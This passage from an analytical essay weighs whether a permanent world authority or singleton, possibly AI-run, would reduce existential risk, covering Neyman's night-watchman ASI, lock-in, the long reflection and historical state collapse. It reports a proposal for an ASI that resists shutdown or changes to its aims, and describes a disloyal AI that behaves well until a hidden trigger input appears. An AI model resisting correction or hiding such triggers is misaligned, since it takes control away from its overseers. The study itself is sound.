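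Bostrom imagined a barely noticeable machine that guaranteed security, which would be a singleton of this kind. He warned against assuming that it would behave like a large human bureaucracy, meddling in details and expanding its own powers. It might even encourage diversity if that served its goals. He claimed only that some singletons would be like this, which leaves open how to make sure of getting one.

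*AGI and Lock-in* describes a more general version of the idea, in which an institution resists all change except from endorsed sources, such as voting or moral reflection. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think some stability of this sort may be necessary to keep values open, because otherwise somebody may eventually lock in bad ones. The founders would have to make permanent both the ban on extinction-level weapons and the procedure for changing everything else. That procedure would not be neutral, since one vote per country would probably lead to different values from one vote per person.

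Neyman (2025) makes a more detailed proposal in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. The proposed artificial superintelligence (ASI) is named after the "night-watchman state", an idea popularized by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Such a state protects people from violence and theft, keeps a monopoly on force, and does little else. Neyman would apply the same principle to relations between countries. The United States and China might agree to build the system instead of racing each other to superintelligence. The proposal assumes that engineers already know how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals they give it.

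The night watchman would have these main duties:

- Stop invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, but leave ordinary crime to national governments.
- Block or audit any AI system that could rival it, while improving itself so that it can safely allow others to become more capable.
- Resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures agreed in advance.
- Stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early.
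- Prevent other kinds of lock-in, such as a dictatorship enforced by AI.

Neyman explains the rule about space by imagining a 1700 treaty that gave England the whole Milky Way except Earth in exchange for parts of Canada. Nobody today would feel bound by it, because the other powers could not have known what they were giving up and had no right to speak for later generations.

The major powers could amend the night watchman's duties, or retire it, by consensus. Neyman would avoid naming countries in the amendment rules, because the United States and China may not be important a century later.

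The night watchman would probably count as a singleton. Bostrom's definition requires the ability to control taxation and territory, and a machine that could defeat every army would have that ability even if its rules prohibited it from collecting taxes.

### Whether it would stay limited

Several readers of Neyman's post objected to how much power even these few duties require. The night watchman would have to search for hidden weapons, overpower any state, restrict AI development and decide who may leave for space. One reader considered this very close to global authoritarianism, and an existential risk in itself.

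*AGI and Lock-in* supports the objection. According to the paper, a dominant institution trying to preserve any set of values for millions of years would need enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or settling space beyond its reach. The night watchman needs nearly the same powers, so anyone who gained control of it could use them to entrench their own values.

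Bostrom explains why this would be worse than the corruption of an ordinary state. A badly run country may fall behind its competitors, lose people through emigration, or face invasion, and its neighbours show reformers that life could be better. A singleton has no neighbours to create these pressures or provide an example. He suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, but a bad one could abolish them.

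One reply concerns surveillance. A human inspector who searches a laboratory for banned weapons also learns other secrets and cannot forget them. A commenter on Neyman's post pointed out that an AI inspector's memory could be erased afterwards, leaving only a report about the weapons. Another commenter answered that people would have little reason to believe a promise to erase it, and that governments would be tempted to use the searches for other purposes. Rival states could inspect the software together, but the Underhanded C Contest showed that expert reviewers can miss sabotage.

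Neyman also suggests dividing the night watchman's powers. One system could decide what to do, a second could check that the decision falls within the agreed duties, and a third could carry it out. If each had an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, and abuse required all three to be corrupt, the chance of abuse would be one in a million. But if each also had a 1% chance of wrongly blocking a necessary action, the night watchman would have about a 3% chance of failing to act in an emergency. Dividing power to prevent tyranny can therefore weaken protection against extinction. And if all three systems shared a design flaw, the chance of abuse could be close to 1%.

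One critic would prefer several night watchmen with separate territories, so that people could move to the one they liked best. This would make tyranny less likely, but even one lax watchman might let someone build a weapon that could kill everyone everywhere, which is the danger the system is meant to prevent.

The amendment rule involves a similar trade-off. If ten powers must all agree, and each has an independent 80% chance of supporting a good amendment, the amendment has only an 11% chance of passing, so the original rules would be nearly permanent. If a bare majority were enough, a temporary coalition could dismantle the protection. The founders could reduce this problem by making the ban on extinction-level weapons very hard to change and all other rules much easier to change.

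Some of the duties also require moral and political judgements. Commenters asked what the night watchman would do if China sent police to Taiwan to make arrests, or if a persecuted minority tried to secede from a state that was massacring it. Neyman admits that the founders might have to make an exception for Taiwan to get China to join. Banning war would also change how states bargain, since war is currently the fallback when negotiations fail. Existing borders could become the fallback on Earth, but unclaimed space has none, so the founders might have to settle early some of the questions they had hoped to leave open.

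These are serious objections to the claim that a night watchman would lock in almost nothing, but they don't favour a singleton with fixed values. That singleton would need the same powers and could be corrupted in the same way, and it would have no legitimate means of correcting its mistakes. It would be safer in one respect, because nobody could misuse an amendment procedure to weaken its protection. How much safer depends on how well a limited singleton could protect its own amendment procedure.

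### The price of waiting

If no limited authority is available, humanity can found a singleton with today's values or wait in an open world until it has better ones. Waiting has a price, because humanity may die out in the meantime. Let h be the hazard per century, V_0 the value of the future if humanity locks in its values now, and V_n its value if humanity survives and locks them in after n centuries. Waiting has the higher expected value if:

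(1 − h)^n × V_n > V_0

This assumes that founding the singleton is equally risky at either time, and that the future is so long that the waiting period hardly matters. With a 1% hazard per century, waiting ten centuries lowers the chance of survival by about 9.6%, so the later values must make the future more than 10.6% better to justify the wait. With a 20% hazard per century, they must make it more than 25% better to justify waiting one century.

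| Hazard per century | Improvement needed for 1 century | For 10 centuries | For 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 830% | about 5 billion-fold |
| 1% | 1% | 10.6% | 173% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10.5% |
| One in a million | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

Under the survival-only rule, by contrast, no improvement in values can compensate for any risk of extinction, so humanity should wait to found the authority only if waiting would make founding it safer.

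Waiting is much less risky if the hazard is falling. In an example from Ord, quoted in *What is existential security?*, the hazard starts at 1% per century and falls by a tenth each century. The total risk over all future time is then about 9.5%, almost exactly the same as for ten centuries at a constant 1%.

How long to wait also depends on how quickly values improve. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), a theoretical paper on decision-making, finds that someone who refines their values before acting does better than someone who maximizes their current ones, if refinement has no drawbacks. If it does, they face an optimal-stopping problem, in which they must decide when further reflection would do more harm than good. Here the drawback is the risk of extinction. If that risk is h per century, waiting another century is worthwhile only if it improves the future by a proportion greater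 than h/(1 − h).

Suppose today's values would achieve half of what the best values could, and each century of reflection closes a tenth of the remaining gap. If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, humanity should lock in its values immediately, because the first century of reflection would improve the future by only 10%. If the risk is 1%, it should wait 17 centuries. Its values would then achieve about 92% of what the best values could, but it would have had a 16% chance of dying out while waiting. If the risk is one in a million, it should wait about 103 centuries.

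Faster thinking would also make reflection less risky. In *For A Deep Reflection*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI might eventually help people make more progress in a few years than they could make alone in a thousand. If ten years were enough, the future would need to improve by only 2.3% to offset the risk, even at 20% per century. This assumes that the risk per year stays the same. But AI that speeds up moral philosophy could also speed up weapons research, and a decade might then be as dangerous as a century is now.

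### Two ways for an open world to end

Waiting also gives others time to lock in their own values. If the risk of lock-in accumulates, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue, declining to found a singleton cannot keep values open forever.

Suppose an open world has a 1% chance of extinction and a 2% chance of lock-in each century. It then has a 3% chance of ending each century and lasts about 33 centuries on average. Because lock-in is twice as likely as extinction, the open world ends in lock-in two times out of three. It has only about a 5% chance of still being open after 100 centuries.

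This weakens the singleton's survival advantage. With a constant 1% hazard and no lock-in, a perfectly safe singleton looks better at any transition risk below 100%. But if lock-in also ends the danger of extinction, the open world has a 67% chance of long-run survival. In that case, founding a singleton now improves humanity's chances only if the transition risk is below 33%.

It also weakens a common objection to the singleton, that it would destroy a freedom that could otherwise last forever. In this model, founding a singleton now ends openness about 33 centuries earlier, on average, than it would otherwise have ended. After that, the choice is between the founder's values and whatever values would have been locked in later, which could be better or much worse.

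Waiting longer also has a larger downside. Over ten centuries, there is a 26% chance that the world stops being open before anyone can use what they have learned. To be worthwhile, waiting must improve the future by about 12% if a lock-in during that time would be as good as one chosen today, and by about 36% if it would be worthless.

But lock-in doesn't always make the world safe. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also call it lock-in when independent groups set out to colonize space in different directions and can never coordinate again. That might make the danger permanent. If half of all lock-ins left the 1% hazard in place, the open world's chance of long-run survival would fall from 67% to 33%.

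An open world could also end well, by creating an authority that prevents both extinction and premature lock-in. The table adds this possibility to the original figures, on the assumption that such an authority never fails once created.

| Chance per century of creating the limited authority | World ends in extinction | World ends in lock-in | World becomes secure with open values |
|---|---|---|---|
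| 0% | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| 1% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 8% | 15% | 77% |

In this model, humanity does best by creating the limited authority quickly and then taking its time over values.

### The long reflection

Ord recommends the same order in *The Precipice*. He argues that humanity should first reach existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. It should then begin the long reflection, a period for working out what kind of future would be best, before committing to one. In a 2020 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he said the reflection could last as long as it needs to.

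Ord's proposed "long reflection" would aim for a final answer about the best kind of future. According to passages quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022), if moral questions have no true answers, Ord would accept the answer people would converge on after ideal reflection. If people never converge, he would accept the best available compromise. He guessed that the process would be worth spending centuries or more on.

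MacAskill has suggested much longer periods. In interviews from 2018 that MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, he imagined ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years, and elsewhere mentioned a million years. If the future lasts a billion years, a million years is 0.1% of it. With a hazard of one in a million per century, waiting that long would also lower the chance of survival by about 1%, so reflection would have to improve the future by just over 1% to make up for the delay. With a hazard of 1% per century, humanity would almost certainly die out first, so security has to come before a very long reflection.

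MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell an advanced AI system to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted AI systems to offer arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people made the final judgement, at least at first.

The economist Robin Hanson objects that a long reflection would require far more control than preventing extinction does. In passages quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small, ordinary choices add up within decades to changes that would be impractical to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take an actual world government, much more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war and pandemics. He adds that people would get used to a static society, and that if a small group could veto any proposal to end the reflection, it might go on forever.

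One reader replied that the reflection would only require forbidding changes that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Hanson answered that perhaps nothing except extinction is impossible to reverse, given enough effort and coordination. This makes the boundary hard to draw, but it also suggests that a night watchman could let society change freely and prevent only extinction, permanent seizures of power, and large claims to space. Leaving values open in this way risks letting them drift for the worse without anyone choosing it.

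Another criticism, reported in EA Forum's *Long reflection*, is that to become secure, humanity may have to make the very decisions the reflection was supposed to postpone, such as irreversible ones about global governance, space and human enhancement. The night watchman's founders would face this problem when they decided who could amend its rules. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a more gradual process in which a society first makes itself stable in general ways and then becomes more confident of its values over hundreds of years. They add that this could also happen under a small ruling group, with most people having no part in the reflection.

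Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, doubts that leaving decisions to later generations is as valuable as it sounds. Doing so works best if careful, compassionate people control the future, but they would avoid most of the worst outcomes anyway. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from events that slip out of their control. A limited singleton is therefore better than one with fixed values only if the people who can change its values are more likely to improve them than worsen them.

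Ord told 80,000 Hours that today's political debate falls far short of what a long reflection would need. He was somewhat hopeful because philosophers and writers are already discussing ideal futures while nobody can yet bring one about, which leaves little to fight over.

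## Whether a permanent authority could keep its own risk near zero

A singleton protects humanity only as long as it works, whether it fixes its values or leaves them open. The argument's second premise is that a singleton could reduce the residual hazard to almost nothing and keep it there for as long as humanity might otherwise last. No government has lasted more than a tiny fraction of that time.

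*AGI and Lock-in* makes the most detailed case that a future authority could keep its own risk near zero. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that AI systems can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person can. They argue that an institution run by such systems could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years. It would have to preserve its values exactly, keep acting on them as the world changed, and stop anyone from overthrowing it.

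### Storing values without errors

Written laws record too little to settle every new question. For example, nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a technology invented last year. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest storing values in digital minds, which could be emulations of the founders' brains or AI systems that had spent a long time asking the founders what they would want in unusual cases. When a hard question came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of one of these minds and ask it to decide.

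Copies of an institution's values can become corrupted, but keeping several makes it easy to correct errors. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption per century, independently of the others. At the end of each century, the institution compares the copies and replaces any that disagree with the majority. It loses the original values only if more than half of the copies become corrupted in the same century.

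| Copies | Chance per century of losing the values |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion |

Each time the institution adds two copies, one more copy has to fail before the values are lost, which alone would multiply the chance of loss by about 1%. The number of combinations of failures also grows, but less than fourfold. Each added pair therefore makes the loss at least 25 times less likely, so the risk falls exponentially with the number of copies.

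With 11 copies, the chance of losing the values in the next billion years is about 0.4%. To have a chance of keeping them forever, the institution would have to go on adding copies, but very slowly, as with Sandberg and Armstrong's backup copies of civilization. To keep the risk in century t below 1/t², for example, it would need only 19 copies a billion years from now.

Duplication also protects calculations from errors. The institution can run each step on several machines and use the most common answer in the next step. The number of machines needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation with 10^20 steps needs about twice as many machines per step as one with 10^10.

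All of this depends on errors being independent. A meteor that hits a building destroys every copy inside, so the institution should spread its copies around the world. But a flaw in shared software, or a skilled attacker, could affect copies everywhere at once. If such an event has a one in a million chance of happening each century, extra copies cannot reduce the total risk below that, and the institution will almost certainly lose its values within a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger events, so they treat worldwide catastrophes and deliberate attacks as separate problems.

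### Preventing drift

Even a perfectly stored mind may change once it starts working. An AI system that runs part of the world has to learn new facts and methods. If its values are bound up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, learning could alter them. The meaning of its goals might also become unclear. A system created to protect "people" may have to decide whether an emulated brain is a person.

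*AGI and Lock-in* suggests several protections against drift. The institution could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier, tested state. For an important decision, it could start many copies of the original mind, give them the evidence in different orders, and let them discuss their conclusions. Systems that had learned less, and were therefore less likely to have drifted, could supervise those that had learned a great deal.

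Majority votes can remove random drift, just as they remove random storage errors. They help much less against an argument that would change every copy's mind in the same direction. A thousand identical judges who read the same persuasive argument may all reach the same new conclusion, and their agreement would not show whether they are still loyal to the founders.

The supervisors could reject a conclusion that the original mind would clearly have opposed. If the problem persisted, the institution could keep its systems away from the argument. In the extreme, it could ban philosophy or stop all technological progress so that no new questions arose. Such extreme caution about values can make the institution more stable but humanity less safe. A society that stopped its technology too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the ageing Sun made it uninhabitable, or might fail to recognize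 a danger that its founders had not known about.

Testing could also fail to expose a disloyal AI system. Some numbers are too hard for anyone to factorize today, although anyone can check the factors once somebody finds them. A disloyal system could behave perfectly until it saw the factors of such a number, and then turn against the institution. Testers could not create that situation because they would not know the factors. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose supervising systems closely whenever they meet an input of this kind, and developing tools that reveal what a system is thinking.

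These methods all depend on solving AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people give them. It was unsolved when *AGI and Lock-in* appeared in 2023 and still is in late 2026. A dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than companies do now. It could use slow and expensive methods, because it could stop anyone else from running faster but less trustworthy systems. It could also make do with AI of roughly human ability. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this version is probably solvable with enough time and money.

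### Stopping rivals

The institution would also need enough military and economic power to stop other people from building weapons of mass destruction or creating a rival. *AGI and Lock-in* considers an extreme case in which each person is watched at all times by their own loyal AI system. In 2022, renting computer chips with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times world GDP.

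But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. The cost of this surveillance would fall to about a fifth of 2022 world GDP within 20 years at the slower rate, or to about 2% within ten years at the faster rate. It could become affordable, and the institution would probably need much less surveillance than this.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most uncertain here about computer security. Someone might find a way to hack the systems of a highly centralized world and do damage everywhere, whereas the same attack on a divided world would do only local damage. Backup copies would not help much if they all ran the software the attacker had learned to break.

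### How long it might last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilization on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, since it could do so without changing at all. They think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for trillions of years if aliens do not interfere, and that the arguments justify at least a 20% chance. They consider their case solid on storing values and suppressing rivals, but they are less sure about alignment and drift because they cannot rule out sources of drift that nobody has thought of.

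They also make three exceptions. An alien civilization might be stronger than the institution, although the first encounter is probably billions of years away. Usable energy will eventually run out. And physicists have studied the universe for only a few hundred years, so something unexpected could happen over the next trillion years.

These estimates concern what a rich and determined institution could achieve, not what a singleton probably would. Suppose there is a 60% chance that lasting stability is possible, and that the founders are certain to achieve it if it is. With a 10% transition risk, their chance of creating a lasting authority is 54%. Shulman puts humanity's chance of becoming very safe without a full singleton above 50%, so on these numbers the singleton has no clear advantage.

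### When the regime ends and when humanity ends

An institution can be stable without keeping people alive. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a pandemic would not threaten an institution run by AI, because computers do not catch diseases and the institution would not need people. It could therefore carry on after a pandemic had killed everyone. A lasting institution reduces the residual hazard only if it aims to protect people and does so well.

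A regime can also fall while humanity survives, as has happened many times. Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* describes Samuel Arbesman's analysis of 41 ancient empires, which lasted 220 years on average. An old empire was no more likely to fall in the next year than a young one. At that constant rate, an empire has about a 37% chance of collapsing in any given century and about a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

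Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the analysis with 168 empires from the past 5,000 years. They lasted 298 years on average, and the median was 210 years. This is close to the median of about 207 years that the average would imply if an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age. Ciliberti notes that the data give no significant evidence against a constant risk, but do not prove it.

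A larger study, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), found instead that the risk of a premodern state ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then levelled off. The study used one database of 324 states from 2000 BC to AD 1800 and another of 291 societies, according to co-author Luke Kemp's BBC article *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The pattern remained when the researchers left out dynasties, which often end because of succession disputes.

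States therefore age differently from people. A person's risk of dying roughly doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), so hardly anyone lives much beyond 100. Because the risk for states stops rising, a few last far longer than the rest. But to have a real chance of lasting forever, a regime would need its risk to keep falling as it got older, and none of these studies found that pattern.

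The studies also define the end of a state quite broadly. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) includes coups and the change from the Roman Republic to the Roman Empire, as well as complete social collapses. Ciliberti counts the Roman and Byzantine empires as one long-lived state but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Even after a complete collapse, many communities survived and some prospered.

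The collapse of these states is weak evidence about how dangerous the fall of a world government would be. Humanity survived every collapse, but no ancient empire had weapons that could kill everyone. The data are useful mainly for estimating how often a regime might need replacing.

### The cost of replacing a regime

Suppose a world government lasts three centuries on average, like Ciliberti's empires, and humanity faces no extinction risk while it exists. When it falls, the world is open again for about a century, with an extinction risk of 1% per century, until somebody founds a new government. If founding a government adds no risk, humanity survives for about 400 centuries on average, compared with 100 in a permanently open world.

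But each new government brings its own transition risk. If that risk is 1% every time, including the first, humanity survives for about 200 centuries on average. If it is 10%, the average falls to about 33 centuries, and humanity would have been much safer in the open world. The two options are about equally safe when the risk is 3%.

Humanity faces a transition risk of 10% only once if a singleton lasts forever, but every few centuries if it keeps collapsing. A regime's collapse can therefore endanger humanity even if the collapse itself kills nobody.

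### Whether the past is a good guide

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that past governments fell for reasons that a future world authority could avoid. Foreign enemies destroyed many of them. Hitler wanted a Reich that would last a thousand years, but it lost a war after 12 years. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime just by being richer and happier. A world authority would face neither threat because there would be no foreign countries.

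Leaders also die, and their successors often want something different. But AI systems need not die, and medicine might eventually stop people from ageing. Ending ageing may matter less than it seems. An analysis by Sandberg, which the paper cites, suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. New technologies have also changed values, as printing did when it helped spread Protestantism, but this would stop once nothing important was left to invent. Past rulers depended on soldiers and officials who could turn against them, whereas loyal AI systems could do the same jobs without rebelling.

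Ciliberti's explanation for the constant risk of collapse partly supports this view. Empires compete with neighbours who are also adapting, so a long history of success does not make an empire safer. If competition keeps the risk from falling, a world without competitors might be more stable.

Removing foreign rivals could also leave a state to collapse from within. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation of agricultural states in which about 30% of states collapsed because of internal crises and their neighbours took over the rest. Larger states were more likely to collapse internally because few rivals were strong enough to invade them, and all of the largest empires ended this way. Crises came when a growing population produced more elites than the state had positions for.

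Lawson and Oak (2014), in *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, reach a similar conclusion by modeling how groups within a state decide whether to rebel. In their model, the state is least stable when its leaders are most powerful, because political inequality has built up by then and a little discontent can cause a sudden collapse. Lawson and Oak lacked precise historical data, so they tested how sensitive the model was to its assumptions.

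Both models give reason for caution about a world government run by people. They are weaker evidence against one run by loyal AI systems, because it would have no elite competing for jobs and could defeat any group that rebelled. Given the historical evidence, the second premise therefore depends heavily on AI alignment.

### Collective suicide

Hanson, who objected to the long reflection, also argues that world government would be dangerous even if it had no enemies. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, he compares it to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when the mood turns suicidal. To live for 83 years, that person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. People have some protection because part of a person may want to die while the rest does not.

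A government with the power to destroy civilization has the same problem. A spell of paranoia or a refusal to listen to reason could be enough to make it use that power, even if it did not want to die. If its mood changed every month, then to keep the risk to one in a million per century, it would have to keep the chance of a fatal mood below about one in 1.2 billion per month. Hanson calculates that if the mood changed every second, the government would need about 10^20 safe moods in a row to last a trillion years.

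In a divided world, if one power destroys itself, others can take over its land and resources. Hanson thinks this competition is a more reliable protection than any central government, but it works only if the others survive. Suppose there are ten powers, each as likely to destroy itself as a singleton would be. If one in ten of these disasters also killed everyone else, the divided world would be as dangerous as the singleton. If only one in 100 did, the divided world would be ten times safer. If all of them did, it would be nearly ten times more dangerous.

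Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for settlements too far apart to destroy one another easily, and weakest on a planet where several countries have weapons that could kill everyone. One reader similarly suggested in reply that a world government could reduce the number of actors who have such weapons.

The same reader doubted that governments change their minds as randomly as Hanson supposes. The reader argued that new opinions in the United States may have to last four years before their supporters gain a majority in Congress, and that a well-designed government is unlikely to switch suddenly from sane policies to mad ones. The reader also noted that most historical mass suicides were by communities that had lost a battle and wanted to avoid capture, so the winners would survive.

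A government that used the methods in *AGI and Lock-in*, regularly resetting its AI systems and requiring many copies to agree, should have very few random changes in behavior. But it would still be vulnerable to mistakes shared by all the copies. Independent powers are more likely to make different mistakes, and one may notice what another has missed. A single world authority gives up this outside correction, and making its AI copies more alike does not replace it.

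In a later post, *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson worries more about a world government that never dies. He now thinks it would be hard for a catastrophe to end civilization permanently, since the Earth can support advanced life for another half a billion years. A full-scale nuclear war today would not be enough. He thinks it more likely that a permanent government will stop anyone from settling other stars, perhaps because it fears that the settlers' descendants will come back and fight for control of the Earth.

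A permanent world government that kept everyone on Earth could protect humanity for hundreds of millions of years and still lead to its extinction when the planet became uninhabitable. One reader doubted that any government could keep people from leaving for so long. If one did, the remaining risk of extinction would be very low at first and reach 100% at the end, so a low risk today does not guarantee indefinite survival.

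### Dangers that a world government might add

A government can also create new dangers while trying to prevent old ones. One critic of the vulnerable world hypothesis argues that the surveillance state it describes would probably increase the total risk. Such a state must stay in power before it can protect anybody, and the critic expects it to do so as many regimes have, by killing opponents, blaming minorities and holding back any technology that could make its subjects more powerful.

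It would also want the best weapons for itself. Bostrom suggests that a global institution could keep nuclear weapons in case a country tried to break away. It would need powerful AI to monitor everyone. According to the critic, a government determined to stay ahead of its subjects would end up searching for black balls on purpose. Its restrictions could also delay protective inventions, such as better vaccines, that might make much of the surveillance unnecessary.

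A government with enough power to reduce the risk might still not do so. Many countries could stop subsidizing fossil fuels and wasteful farming at any time, but they don't because the people who benefit are well organized. The critic expects narrow interest groups to fight even harder for control of a world government, since they would have much more to win.

Much of this argument is about atrocities and stagnation, which are excellent reasons to fear a world government but fall short of extinction. A state with very advanced AI might not need to kill its opponents, because they could not threaten it. The point about weapons is more relevant to survival, because even a state with no rivals could build weapons capable of killing everyone and then have a civil war or an accident.

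Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that rivalry is a major reason states build biological weapons. The Soviet biological weapons programme could produce up to 90 tons of smallpox, and it accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Without a powerful enemy, the Soviet Union would have had much less reason to take these risks. Jebari and Adler expect world governance to reduce the danger from war, arms races, pandemics and most other sources, partly because countries would trust one another more and spend less on their armed forces.

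This seems right for a government that most people accept, but a government facing constant rebellion would still have enemies to arm itself against. Jebari and Adler also allow that some risk of extinction may remain. They expect world governance to give humanity time to find other ways to become safe, which is a more modest claim than the second premise.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney proposes a worldwide federal system that might avoid the dangers of a central arsenal. Nobody could use the most destructive weapons unless several separate authorities agreed, so no single government would control them all. This could be safer than a singleton, but the system would have to survive disagreements among the authorities for as long as the weapons existed.

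### The danger of founding a singleton

Bostrom has warned about founding a singleton by force. A country can often recover from losing an ordinary war within decades, but it may never recover from losing a struggle over a permanent world authority, so it has a much stronger reason to attack before its rival succeeds. If the technology needed to create a singleton also gave whoever struck first a decisive advantage, both sides would have a reason to hurry.

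Jebari and Adler argue that a war between great powers is far more likely to cause extinction than terrorism or a small war, because only great powers could use nuclear weapons on the necessary scale. But a failed takeover attempt could be dangerous even without a war, because countries that feared a takeover might secretly build new weapons and neglect safety. Those weapons could outlast the crisis.

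It is hard to say how likely such a war would be. In 1947, the political theorist James Burnham predicted that nuclear weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilization or to a world empire that controlled them all. Neither has happened in nearly 80 years. Governments may be better at avoiding both outcomes than Burnham thought, or they may have been lucky.

A world authority could also develop peacefully. Jebari and Adler describe the political scientist Alexander Wendt's theory that people want others to recognize them as equals, and that only a world state can guarantee this recognition. Wendt guesses that one will form within about 200 years.

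Suppose founding a singleton by force today carries a 10% transition risk, while founding one peacefully in 200 years carries a 2% risk. If the open world's hazard is 1% per century, humanity has a 96% chance of surviving both the wait and the peaceful founding, compared with 90% if someone uses force now. If the hazard is 20% per century, the chance with waiting falls to about 63%. So only someone who thinks the open world is very dangerous has a survival-based reason to prefer force.

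Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that countries might avoid a sudden struggle by increasing stability gradually. A new institution could first aim to last a few decades, then work towards lasting a few centuries. But the institution would be weakest in its early years, when its rivals were still strong enough to attack it.

For a singleton run by AI, the systems that enforce its rules could be more dangerous than a war over its founding. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if people fail to solve alignment, the likely result is a world ruled by misaligned AI. Suppose the attempt to found a singleton has a 30% chance of causing a great-power war, and such a war has a 3% chance of killing everyone. The risk of extinction from war is then 0.9%. If there is also a separate 5% chance that the AI systems kill everyone, the total risk of extinction from the transition is about 5.9%, most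 of it from AI. But a world without a singleton might build similar AI systems anyway, so only the extra risk from founding the singleton should count against it.

### Testing stability in advance

Nobody could watch a human government for long enough to show that its risk of failure was as low as one in a million per century. Digital minds would be easier to test, since researchers could run many copies at once and faster than real time. If failures were independent of one another, and the copies ran for a combined three million centuries without one, researchers could be 95% confident that the risk was below one in a million per century.

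But copies with the same design would share its hidden flaws, and a simulation might never include the situation that exposes them. A more informative test would have several teams design AI judges separately and look for cases that make them drift or fail. Combining the judges would greatly reduce the risk if those from different teams went wrong in different cases. But if they kept going wrong in the same cases, redundancy would offer little protection, and a singleton's chance of lasting would depend on whether those cases ever came up in the real world.

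Countries could also test whether an authority would use its power well. They could first give a joint institution control over one dangerous technology, such as the equipment needed to make new viruses, and see whether it resisted bribery, hacking and political pressure. If member states often managed to evade its rules or turn them against their rivals, that would be strong evidence against giving a similar institution control of everything. A few decades of good behaviour would be much weaker evidence in its favour, because Scheffer and colleagues found that states are safest when they are young.

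## How much worse the locked-in values may be under each rule

A singleton that was certain to last could still be a bad choice if its values were bad enough, and maxipok doesn't always account for this. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world government that would bring a 1% gain from preventing extinction this century but a permanent 5% loss of value. Maxipok recommends this government because the rule counts the gain (its existential impact) but not the loss (its trajectory impact).

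MacAskill and Assadi interpret maxipok as the claim that, when the stakes for the long-term future are highest, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in existential impact. "Near-best" might mean achieving 90% of the greatest possible gain, and "close to near-best" 88%. The world government is a counterexample because leaving the world open is the better option overall but has none of the available existential impact.

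The example combines a danger that lasts one century with a loss that lasts forever. MacAskill and Assadi suggest elsewhere that major treaties could include reauthorization clauses, requiring governments to renew a treaty or let it lapse. If such a clause eventually ended the world government and its effects, founding it could be worthwhile. A 5% loss over a fifth of the future is as bad as a 1% risk of losing all of it, so the government would be the better option if its effects lasted less than a fifth of humanity's remaining time.

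### A risk that returns every century

The government also looks better if the danger, like the loss, is permanent. Suppose the open world faces the 1% risk in every century and the government removes it for good. MacAskill and Assadi do not work through this case, so the figures from here on are new calculations that extend their example. These calculations initially rest on three assumptions: founding the government is safe, it never fails, and the value of the future is the sum of the values of its centuries.

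Ord represents the value of humanity's future as the area under a curve whose height is the value of each moment. If the height also reflects the chance that humanity is still alive, the open world's curve starts at about 100% and falls by about 1% per century, while the government's stays at 95%. The open world's curve drops below the government's in the sixth century, but its early lead keeps its total area larger until the tenth, when the government's total reaches the equivalent of 9.5 centuries at full value and the open world's reaches 9.47.

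Break-even quality is the value a locked-in world must produce per century, as a share of what an open world produces, for the two to have equal expected value. It depends on how many centuries we count.

| Centuries counted | Expected centuries survived in the open world | Break-even quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 5 | 4.85 | 97% |
| 10 | 9.47 | 94.7% |
| 100 | 62.8 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99 | 9.9% |
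| 10,000 | 99 | 1% |

The open world's expected survival never exceeds 99 centuries, however many we count, while the singleton's grows by one century for each century we add. Over 10,000 centuries, a singleton that is only 2% as good per century as the open world has about twice the expected value.

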